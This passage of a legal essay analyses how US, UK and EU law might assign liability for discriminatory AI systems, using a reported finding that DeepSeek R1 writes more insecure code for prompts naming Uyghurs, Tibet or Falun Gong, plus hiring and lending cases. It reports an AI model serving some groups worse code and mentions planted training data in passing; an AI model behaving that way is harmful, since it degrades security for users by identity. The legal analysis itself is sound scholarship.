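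American lawyers originally used the term proxy discrimination for deliberate conduct, such as choosing a postcode because of who lived there. Such conduct is still disparate treatment, but US law generally treats the result as disparate impact when a model finds the proxy by itself. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whose definition Weerts and colleagues discuss, reserve the term for cases where the proxy is useful to the model because of its connection with the trait. For example, membership of a support group for Huntington's disease predicts medical costs because it reveals who has the gene. If R1 writes worse code for Tibet because it associates Tibetans with rebellion, the place name is a proxy in roughly this sense. But a paired test could show exactly the same gap if the model had simply seen little good code from Tibet, in which case the place name would not be a proxy in this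 sense.

### Whose intent counts?

Several groups of people shape a model, and any of them might be biased. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter lists the main ones: the many people whose decisions make up the training data, the developers who select the data and test the model, and the people who use it. The chapter gives no general answer and notes that the companies and datasets involved can differ each time someone uses a system.

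US employment law has a rule for some cases in which an unbiased person makes a decision influenced by someone who is biased. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist whose supervisors resented his military duties. They gave him a disciplinary warning and later reported him for violating it. A human resources executive who did not share their hostility fired him, relying partly on their report. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of the forbidden bias, intends to bring about a dismissal or similar penalty, and proximately causes it, meaning directly enough for the law to recognize. Lawyers call this the cat's paw rule, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The case concerned a law protecting military service, but the Court noted that the law's wording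 was very similar to that of Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination.

A model trained on biased data is like the executive who trusted the report. Whether the rule applies depends on the people who produced the data.

| Source of the data | Biased motive | Intended to harm future applicants | Worked for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager who marks down women, knowing that the scores will train the hiring model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
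| Recruiters whose old decisions later became training data | Possibly | No, they were judging other people | Yes, if the data are the employer's own |
| Writers of hostile web pages | Often | No | No |
| An outsider who plants bad examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inexperienced programmers whose code the developer collected | No | No | No |

Only the manager clearly fits the rule. When the bias comes from old recruiting decisions, the most common source of biased hiring data, the claimant would need a court to relax the requirement that the biased person intended the harm. The claimant might argue that a recruiter who wanted fewer women in the company intended the harm in a general way. Causation would still be difficult to prove when one recruiter's decisions are a small part of the data. The rule would help R1's coding customers little, because it concerns employment and the likely sources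 of the bias are people outside DeepSeek.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would not require proof of a guilty mind. They point out that the law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind to protect human freedom. People might stop speaking, for example, if any honest mistake could lead to a lawsuit. A program has no freedom to protect, so Ayres and Balkin would presume that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies behind it would have to take reasonable care in designing, training and using it. In their view, a company should not get an easier standard by replacing a human worker with software.

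They work this out for defamation and copyright, but it fits discrimination awkwardly. Disparate treatment would require showing that R1 wrote insecure code because of the customer's ethnicity, and presuming that it intended the code to be insecure would not establish that. The duty of reasonable care is easier to apply to discrimination, but it would turn the claim into one for negligence. Páez explores negligence claims over hiring software, in which the applicant would have to show that the employer's carelessness caused the discrimination and that the result was reasonably foreseeable. He thinks both are hard to prove when nobody can follow a model's reasoning, and suggests interpreting foreseeability more generously and moving the burden of proof to the employer.

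### Ordering loyalty and getting bad code

CrowdStrike theorizes that R1's insecure code is an unplanned side effect of DeepSeek's deliberate choice to train it for loyalty. If so, DeepSeek's liability for disparate treatment would depend partly on how much of the side effect it expected.

| State of mind | What it would mean here | Disparate treatment in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | DeepSeek wanted Uyghurs to get worse code | Yes |
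| Knowledge | Its tests showed the difference, and it released the model anyway | Disputed |
| Recklessness | It had a specific warning that loyalty training could affect code, and chose not to check | Normally no |
| Foreseeability | It never considered the risk, but a careful developer would have | No, although negligence is possible |

Whether knowledge is enough to prove intent is disputed because tort law and *Feeney* give different answers. In tort law, which covers most civil wrongs, a person intends a result if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. Under *Feeney*, that knowledge isn't enough. Páez describes the intent test in employment cases as equivalent to the one for intentional torts, which would help a claimant whose evidence is an internal test report. A defendant would answer that *Feeney* is the more specific authority, and I expect many American judges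 would agree unless the report showed the model reacting to the group's name.

The content of the loyalty training may matter even more. Suppose DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse requests from Falun Gong, which would explain why the model cited "policies" in its refusals. That would be a deliberate rule about a religious group, and the refusals themselves could be disparate treatment under any statute that covered the service. A claimant could then argue that the insecure code is part of the same wrong. Tort law has a comparable principle, transferred intent, under which someone who tries to punch one person and hits another is liable to the person they hit. Here the group would be the same and only the form of the harm would differ.

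If the training examples only praised the Party and named no ethnic or religious group, DeepSeek would have intended a political bias, and the model would have connected it to Uyghurs without being trained to. The claimant would again face the difficulties of model inference. A court would need the training examples to tell which case occurred, and CrowdStrike did not have them.

### Texas makes the cause decisive

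The Texas Legislature has written the intent requirement into a law specifically about AI. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Under the act, a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate that intent. Governor Greg Abbott signed the law in June 2025 (Ackie, Flores and colleagues, 2025, *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*), and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

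The first draft of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact," and the definition did not mention intent. In March 2025, the legislator who introduced that draft replaced it with the intent-based bill, which Fisher Phillips' *Texas Two-Step* describes as a "soft-touch" approach.

Under the final law, an employer that set its software to reject older applicants would be in violation. If the software had instead learned to reject them from old hiring records, the employer would be in violation only if the state could prove intent in some other way. The law doesn't define intent, so it is unclear whether an employer that discovers the bias and keeps using the software intends to discriminate. The discrimination must also violate another state or federal law, so a deliberate order to write bad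 code for Uyghurs might not be a violation if no civil rights statute covers the code.

The law gives victims no right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. Requiring intent might encourage companies to avoid learning about their models' biases, but the law partly offsets this by protecting a defendant that discovers a violation through its own testing.

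After a complaint through the state's website, the attorney general can demand a description of the training data, the system's known limitations and any other documents reasonably necessary to investigate. This could expose a directive that an outside test would never find. But the website is for consumer complaints, and the law's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. Read literally, that excludes the rejected job applicant and the company that bought insecure code.

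## Claims based on effects: disparate impact

A claimant who cannot prove intent may still be able to sue over a model's results by alleging disparate impact. Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* argues that this theory suits AI because a claimant can point to a model's overall results without knowing what happens inside it. But the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the theory, and the Justice Department now considers its usual version unconstitutional.

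### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had long segregated its jobs by race. On the day in 1965 when Title VII took effect, it began requiring written tests for its better jobs, which already required a high school diploma. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the Black workers who had sued anyway, because both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately and neither was significantly related to doing the work. The Court said Congress had aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

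The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the theory in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989). The workers relied on the contrast between the low-paid line work at Alaskan salmon canneries, done mostly by Filipino and Alaska Native workers, and the better jobs, held mostly by white employees. At one cannery, nonwhite people made up 52% of the line workers but only about 17% of new hires for medical jobs. The Court held that the 17% should instead be compared with the nonwhite share of people qualified for medical jobs. It also required the workers to identify the specific practice behind any disparity. Under the ruling, the employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate.

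Congress reversed the ruling on business reasons in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the duty to identify a practice, with one exception. Claims now follow three steps, which are in section 2000e-2(k) of title 42 of the US Code:

1. The claimant shows that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
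3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative was available and the employer refused to adopt it.

Brookings gives the example of a warehouse that hires only people who can lift 50 pounds, which rules out more women than men. The employer might answer that its staff move heavy boxes all day. A rejected applicant could still win by showing that most of the packages weigh under 25 pounds, or that workers can use machines for the rest.

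None of these steps requires the claimant to explain why the practice affects one group more. If a hiring model rejects too many Uyghur applicants, the test is the same whether the cause is a directive, skewed data or model inference. The clearest ruling on an unexplained disparity comes from the United Kingdom, where the equivalent claim is called indirect discrimination.

### A gap that nobody could explain

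The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before they could seek promotion to certain grades. The test was the same for every job. In 2010 occupational psychologists working for the Home Office reported that the pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, and that the pass rate for candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. Both ratios are about half the American four-fifths threshold, and the probability of either gap arising by chance was 0.1%, but nobody knew what caused them.

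Forty-nine employees, led by an immigration officer named Essop, claimed indirect discrimination. The Home Office argued that they had to prove why their groups did worse. An employment judge agreed, an appeal tribunal disagreed, and the Court of Appeal sided with the Home Office. The court also required each claimant to show that they had failed for the same reason as their group, which was impossible when no one knew the reason.

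The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017). Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, pointed out that no British or European definition of indirect discrimination had ever required an explanation of why a rule disadvantages a group. She gave the example that a job requiring a high chess grade would put women at a disadvantage, even though there is no generally accepted explanation for their lower average grades. She wrote that direct discrimination requires a link between the trait and the treatment, while indirect discrimination requires a link between the rule and the disadvantage. The reasons for the disadvantage can be genetic, social or another of the employer's rules, and the law is meant to reach "hidden barriers which are not easy to anticipate or to spot".

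The claimants still had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, both for the group and for themselves. A candidate who failed because he did not turn up could not rely on the group's results. Some minority candidates had passed, but UKSC Blog notes that this did not matter. The Court sent the claims back to the tribunal without deciding that the test was unlawful, and the Home Office could still try to justify the test there as a proportionate way of choosing people for promotion.

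In a second case decided in the same judgment, the cause was known and involved no hostility. The Prison Service paid chaplains more for longer salaried service, but it had hired no salaried Muslim chaplains before 2002 because it thought there were too few Muslim prisoners. As a result, Muslim chaplains earned an average of £31,847 in 2011, while Christian chaplains earned £33,811. The Court accepted that the pay scale put Muslims at a disadvantage, but the imam who had sued lost because the tribunal had found the scale justified. Skewed training data can similarly carry an old hiring pattern into present decisions.

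A British applicant could rely on the reasoning in *Essop*, almost unchanged, to challenge an employer's use of a hiring model. She would have to show that the model reduced her group's chances and her own, but would not need to investigate how it was trained. The employer would have the harder job of justifying a model whose criteria it might not know. The employer could use performance records to show that people with high scores do better work, but would struggle if it had never compared scores with performance.

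### Can a claimant challenge the whole model?

American claimants do not have to explain the disparity either, but they must name the practice that causes it. That can be difficult when an employer combines a model that scores résumés with other steps, such as a cutoff that removes low scorers and a recruiter who chooses among the rest. If the cause is a directive in the system prompt, such as an instruction to prefer graduates of certain colleges, the claimant can name that instruction. If the cause is skewed data or the model's inference, the claimant may be unable to name anything more specific than the model.

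Plaintiffs may well need only to name the model, without identifying what in it caused the disparity. In *Griggs* the workers challenged whole tests, and nobody had to work out which questions caused the disparity. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the lawsuit over hiring software, the judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the impact claims, which concern Workday's screening algorithm as a whole, to go ahead.

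Claimants may instead use the exception that Congress added in 1991, which lets a court treat an employer's entire decision-making process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". The exception seems to fit neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, because their weights act together and usually no single part corresponds to a rule about education or experience. The memorandum that Congress designated as the official legislative history gives a much simpler example. Alabama had set minimum heights and weights for prison guards as a measure of strength, and the memorandum allows a court to analyze two such requirements as one practice.

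An employer could reply that a tester can analyze a network without taking it apart, by removing one item from the résumés, rewriting the system prompt or moving the cutoff, and then seeing whether the gap changes. That is a good answer for the steps around the model, which a claimant should normally test separately. It is less convincing for the weights, because a change to the résumé that narrows the gap does not isolate a component of the network. The most sensible reading is probably that the network counts as one element. The exception would then matter mainly when the claimant cannot separate the network from the other steps, for instance because the employer kept its final decisions but not the model's scores.

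A challenge to the whole model is also easier to defend against. A defendant can justify "using a model that predicts job performance" much more easily than "deducting points for the word 'women's'", even if both phrases describe the same system. A claimant who can find the specific cause should therefore name it.

Congress added the 1991 exception to Title VII but not to the federal age discrimination statute, and the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that *Wards Cove* still governs age claims. Older applicants must therefore identify a specific practice, even when the parts of an employer's decision process can't be separated. This requirement applies to the age claim in *Mobley*, for which the judge preliminarily approved a collective action in May 2025.

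### Proving that the model causes the gap

A disparate impact claim compares results for real, qualified people, so a paired test, which compares matched copies of one application, does not prove disparate impact by itself. A model that ignores names could still reject more women because it penalizes career breaks. A model that favors one group's names by a percentage point might make no measurable difference in a real pool of applicants, whose qualifications vary far more.

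The claimant therefore needs the employer's applicant records and normally gets them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. In *Wards Cove*, the Court thought that requiring claimants to identify a practice was not too burdensome, partly because the Uniform Guidelines require employers to keep records of how their tests affect each group. Rescinding those guidelines, as the EEOC has proposed, would weaken that reasoning.

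Once the records show a gap, the employer may blame differences in qualifications. A paired test can help here by showing that the model treats equally qualified people differently. But if the model reacts to ethnicity itself, the practice no longer looks neutral, and the claimant would be wise to allege disparate treatment as well. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* points out that discovery in an impact case can also turn up evidence that a model sorts people by a protected trait, which might support a claim the victims didn't know they had.

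### Finding a less discriminatory alternative

Knowing the cause makes an alternative much easier to find. A landlord rejected Mary Louis, a Black woman with a federal housing voucher, because of her score from SafeRent's tenant-screening software. She had not missed a rent payment in 16 years. The Leadership Conference explains that the software ignored the value of vouchers, which covered about 73% of the rent. Black and Hispanic renters are more likely to hold vouchers, so the error hurt them most. The obvious alternative was to count the voucher. SafeRent settled the case for almost $2.3 million.

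Investigators can also find an alternative without knowing the cause. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, accused the lender Upstart of using a model that would charge a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, almost $3,500 more for a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. Upstart changed how its model used information about colleges and appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The monitor found no proxies for race in the model, but the model still approved Black applicants at lower rates. The monitor then identified changes that would reduce the gap.

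Searches like this can work because many different models can be equally accurate overall but wrong about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. A developer can train variants with different inputs or settings, measure each one's accuracy and gap between groups, and choose a fairer variant from those that are about equally accurate.

Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's changes because they would make the model less accurate. The monitor replied that the drop was "so small as to not be meaningful" and believed a court would require the company to accept it. Judges have given little guidance on how much accuracy a company must give up, a question that could decide many AI cases.

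Companies that use someone else's language model usually cannot retrain it in this way, but they can compare suppliers, remove names before the model sees an application, or change the prompt. For a coding tool built on R1, the simplest alternative would be to leave the customer's ethnicity, religion and location out of the system prompt, which has no drawback when the code does not depend on them. Telling the model to ignore these details is less promising, since Agarwal and colleagues found that a similar instruction did not reliably help with mortgage applications.

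The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust employment test scores based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, so an employer probably cannot correct a biased hiring model by adding points for the group the model disadvantages.

### How the cause affects the remedy

Under Title VII, a claimant who proves only disparate impact can win back pay and a court order to change the practice. Compensatory and punitive damages, which together can reach $300,000 per claimant against the largest employers, are available only for intentional discrimination. An employer cannot use business necessity as a defense to intentional discrimination. Evidence that someone told the model to discriminate would therefore increase the possible award and remove the employer's main defense.

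A court order must also specify what has to change. If a system prompt is at fault, the employer can delete a sentence, but if the training data is at fault, the model may have to be retrained by its developer, who may not be a party to the case. A judge who doesn't know the cause can still order the employer to stop using the model or to keep testing it until the gap closes.

### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

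On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC had been enforcing an unconstitutional version of disparate impact. In its view, effects should lead to liability only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, makes three corrections to the existing test.

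| Part of the claim | The 1991 Act | The opinion's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Business necessity | The employer must prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | A practice is good enough if it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and ordinary selection methods are presumed to be job related |
| Causation | The claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity | The claimant must offer specific facts from the first complaint onward, ruling out outside factors and the employer's other practices |
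| Alternative | The claimant must show a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt | The alternative must be equally effective, counting cost and other burdens, and the claimant loses if this is reasonably debatable |

The Office starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids the government to discriminate by race but permits neutral laws with unequal effects. It argues that liability for effects pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did better and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Office reasons that if the government may not discriminate by race, it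 may not pressure private employers to do so.

It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to situations that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office reads Title VII in the same way to avoid having to call the statute unconstitutional.

For AI, this approach would make the cause of the discrimination central again. An employer that unknowingly bought a biased model has no discriminatory intent to uncover, whether the bias came from skewed data or from the model's own inference. Upstart would probably win its dispute with its monitor, because the loss of accuracy was open to debate. A claimant's best chance would be to show that the employer knew about an equally good and cheap alternative and refused it. The Office accepts that such a refusal can support an inference of intent.

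### Replies to the opinion

The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court ruled for the workers despite a finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that there was still a serious risk of such intent, given the company's history of segregation and the timing of the tests. That is a fair reading of the history, but the Court did not base its decision on that risk.

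The 1991 Act is a further problem. Congress wrote that it wanted to restore the meaning "business necessity" had before *Wards Cove*. Even in *Wards Cove*, the Court said an insubstantial justification would not be enough, so requiring only that a practice be "convenient" or "helpful" looks weaker than the standard Congress rejected. The Act's damages rule also treats intentional discrimination and disparate impact as separate wrongs, which would make little sense if impact were only evidence of intent. Morenoff (2026) calls the Office's constitutional analysis admirable, but objects that the Office fails to reconcile its approach with the wording of the Title VII provision that *Griggs* interpreted.

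Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and warns that AI can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. The Office's first correction does not account for this problem. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job related because their connection with work is familiar. There is no such familiar connection for a model with unknown criteria, though an employer could try to show one from the model's results.

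The constitutional worry has some force for AI. An employer that compares several models and picks one for its racial results is taking race into account. But the Office's solution seems to put employers at legal risk either way. It treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance, yet it also treats refusing an equally effective, less harmful alternative as evidence of intent. The Office does not explain how an employer could choose a model because it is fairer without violating the first rule.

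### What the opinion binds

Executive agencies have long followed the Office's opinions by custom, and a 2025 executive order requires officials at independent agencies to follow the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. The opinion therefore governs how the EEOC and the Justice Department enforce Title VII, but it does not bind judges, repeal the 1991 Act or change state law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that, according to lawyers and economists, the opinion cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement.

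A worker must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. But once the agency closes the charge and issues a notice of the right to sue, the worker can go to court, whatever the agency thinks of the theory. The opinion also expressly excludes age claims, such as the one in *Mobley*, because the Constitution does not treat age classifications as strictly as racial ones.

### The wider federal withdrawal

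The opinion is part of a campaign that began in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The agencies have since withdrawn from this enforcement in most areas where AI makes decisions about people.

The EEOC voted on October 28, 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records, which had warned employers that screening out everyone with a record could have a disparate impact. It has also proposed to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. The federal Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

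The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, gave up disparate-impact claims in August. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also abandons the theory, which a majority of commissioners first adopted in 2022, that discrimination could be an unfair business practice in almost any industry. That theory might have covered a coding assistant that served some customers worse than others. The statement does not override state law or stop anyone else from suing. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the agency also released three companies from obligations in earlier settlements.

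The agencies responsible for consumer lending and housing have also rejected or stepped back from disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. In housing, the Supreme Court recognized impact claims in 2015, and no agency can undo that ruling by changing its rules. In lending, however, the Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them, and claimants have long relied on a federal regulation and its official commentary. A lender accused of using a biased model can therefore more easily argue that the Act does not allow impact claims.

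In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), a challenge to a neutral school admissions policy. The question is whether people who allege a racially discriminatory purpose must also prove that their group did worse overall, compared with its share of applicants. The case concerns intent claims, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the answer could affect employment cases.

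### States that still enforce it

Several large states have kept liability for effects or strengthened it, in contrast to Texas.

| State | Law | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| California | Fair Employment and Housing Act, with regulations on automated decisions in force since October 2025 | Employment, including AI screening tools, with a duty to keep records for four years |
| Illinois | Human Rights Act, as amended from January 2026 | Employers' use of AI that has the effect of discriminating |
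| New Jersey | Law Against Discrimination, with disparate-impact rules adopted in December 2025 | Employment, housing, credit, public accommodations and contracting |
| New York | Human Rights Law, as amended in December 2025 | Employment practices with a discriminatory effect |

States can also apply the theory to lenders. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that its AI model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. The Leadership Conference reports that the state accused Earnest of failing to test its models for disparate impact and of training them on arbitrary human decisions. The claim did not depend on the cause, but the state used what it knew about the cause to show what Earnest should have done differently.

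State law matters most for a customer harmed by R1's code. Brookings notes that no federal statute forbids disparate impact in the sale of goods and services generally. The Supreme Court held in *General Building Contractors v. Pennsylvania* (1982) that Section 1981, the federal law on equal rights to make contracts, requires intent. New Jersey's law may be the American law best suited to such a claim, because it covers contracting and protects both national origin and creed. A New Jersey business run by Uyghurs or Falun Gong practitioners could argue that a paid coding service built on R1 gave it worse work, without having to prove why. It would still need to persuade a court that the law covers the quality of software as well as the refusal to sell it.

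## Treating the model as a defective product

A customer who received insecure code from R1 could claim that the product was defective instead of relying on discrimination law. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm that defective products cause. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless or meant harm. A driver whose brakes fail, for example, has to show that the brakes were unsafe, but not what the engineers were thinking. This appeals to people who cannot find out why a model behaves as it does.

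A product liability claim, however, requires that the law treat software as a product and that the harm be of a kind product liability compensates. The second requirement rules out most discrimination.

### Three types of defect

American courts generally recognize three types of product defect. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, defined them in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a cracked neck, and the maker is liable however careful it was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was unreasonably dangerous without it. It has a warning defect if the same is true of better instructions or warnings. Some states also ask whether the product was less safe than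 an ordinary consumer would expect.

| Origin of the behavior | Closest type of defect | What the developer could have done |
|---|---|---|
| A directive from the developer | Design | Leave out the instruction or training |
| Skewed data that met the developer's own standards | Design | Balance or filter the data |
| Bad data that slipped past those standards, or that someone planted | Arguably manufacturing | Nothing further, since care is no defense |
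| Model inference | Design | Test the model for each group and check its output |
| Any of these, once the developer knows | Warning | Tell the companies that use the model |

Most cases fit the design category, because every copy of R1's weights is identical. A claimant usually has to propose a safer design, which can be done without knowing the cause, because some precautions work whatever the cause is. For example, a coding tool could run a security scanner on every program and correct the flaws before delivery. The claim is easier in California. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

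### Inferring a defect from the failure

Sometimes a claimant cannot identify the specific defect because the accident destroyed the evidence. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a woman was driving a ten-day-old car when she heard a loud noise, the steering wheel spun and the car hit a wall. The crash wrecked the front of the car, so nobody could establish what had failed. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that a jury could infer a defect from the accident.

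Under the Restatement's malfunction doctrine, a court may infer a defect if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of something else. When a model writes insecure code, other possible causes include the deployer's settings and a programmer's later edits.

An older rule, res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), lets a court infer carelessness instead of a defect. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He did not have to show what the workers had done wrong, because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone is careless. This rule would help little in a case against DeepSeek, because models built by careful developers also write insecure code.

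### Is a statistical difference a malfunction?

Both rules start from a single event that is suspicious in itself. A program with a security hole is not suspicious in the same way, because R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time even when the prompt mentioned no group. The difference between prompts that name a group and prompts that don't appears only across many outputs, and it doesn't show whether the group's name caused the flaw in any particular program.

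CrowdStrike's figures allow a rough estimate. Out of 1,000 programs for a Tibetan control system, about 272 would have flaws, and about 190 would have had them without the added phrase. The phrase therefore accounts for 82 of the 272, or 30%. In general:

share of flaws due to the phrase = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the flaw rate with the phrase and p₀ is the rate without it. The share exceeds one half only if the phrase more than doubles the flaw rate. With the 22.8% baseline for control systems, the share falls to 16% for Tibet and is only 46% even for the Islamic State.

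An American claimant must normally show that the defect more likely than not caused the harm, so none of these shares is high enough. A federal appeals court applied this standard in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995) by requiring evidence that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

The estimate assumes that the phrase never prevents a flaw, and it combines every kind of flaw. A claimant would do better to test only the flaw that harmed her. Suppose an expert ran the original prompt 100 times with the customer's ethnicity and 100 times without it, and the login check was missing 90 times in the first set and 10 times in the second. The share would be 89%. CrowdStrike's test with the Uyghur website suggests that some flaws behave like this, since R1 produced severe flaws on every repetition, but the company gave no counts.

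The statistics are better evidence that the model as a whole has a defect. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in *Boston Scientific* (2015), after a manufacturer discovered that a seal in some of its pacemakers might fail. The Court held that national courts could treat every pacemaker in the group as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. But the Court relied on the special vulnerability of people with implants, so it may not go as far for a coding tool. Causation was also simpler in that case, because the patients' health insurers claimed the cost of replacing the devices, and the risk of failure alone made the surgery necessary.

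### The new EU law

The most detailed rules for defective AI are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. A directive is an EU law that member states must write into national law.

The law covers products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, but a correction in May 2026 moved the cut-off by a day. R1 came out in January 2025, so the EU's 1985 product liability law probably still governs it, though how far that law covers software is uncertain. A coding tool built on R1 and first sold in 2027 would come under the new law.

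Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software now counts as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The preamble names AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. However, it excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". This could make it harder to bring claims over a coding model, whose output is source code. A claimant can answer that the product is the model, or the finished app that runs the code.

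A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. The law does not divide defects into separate types, and a cybersecurity weakness can be enough to make a product defective. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that nobody told the model to misbehave or that the behavior came from model inference. European Union lawmakers wrote in the preamble that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this causes.

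### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, such as by limiting who sees a document. The defendant may also have to compile new documents from its records. For example, someone suing over R1's behavior might ask for its security tests broken down by customer group.

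The law also tells courts to presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

- The product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The preamble's example of a malfunction is an exploding glass bottle.
- The defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.
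- The product is defective, or the defect caused the damage, or both, if proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure and the claimant shows that what she needs to prove is likely.

The last presumption suits AI best. Under the preamble, which mentions machine learning, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. A good paired test could show that R1 is probably defective. A court might then presume causation under the presumption about typical damage, although DeepSeek could try to rebut it by showing that most of the flaws would have occurred anyway.

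Two of the available defenses depend on what caused the defect. Under one of them, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. DeepSeek might cite Chinese law, but it would have to prove that the law required the defect, and the rules CrowdStrike cites concern political content. It is also unclear whether the defense covers non-EU law. Raising it would amount to admitting that the defect resulted from an instruction.

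The other defense applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. DeepSeek could say that hardly anyone in January 2025 expected political training to affect code, but the defense depends on whether a developer could have discovered the defect, which is easier than explaining it. Paired tests were already an old method, and a developer could have run one without any theory of the cause. The European Union measures this defense against the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance.

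### Free and open-source models

The EU law does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. DeepSeek lets anyone download R1 at no charge, but it also sells access to its models, so a court could treat the free release as commercial. In DeepSeek's favor, the preamble states that putting open-source software in a public repository does not normally count as supplying it to the market. A court could also dispute whether R1 is open source, because the preamble describes software whose source code is open, and DeepSeek has published the weights but not the training data.

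If the exemption applies, a company that builds R1 into a commercial product can be liable for R1's defects while DeepSeek is not. Even without the exemption, that company may be easier to sue than DeepSeek, since it is more likely to have an office and assets in Europe. An EU importer of a foreign company's product is liable too. R1's license disclaims liability, but under EU law such terms have no effect against an injured person.

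### Which countries are ready?

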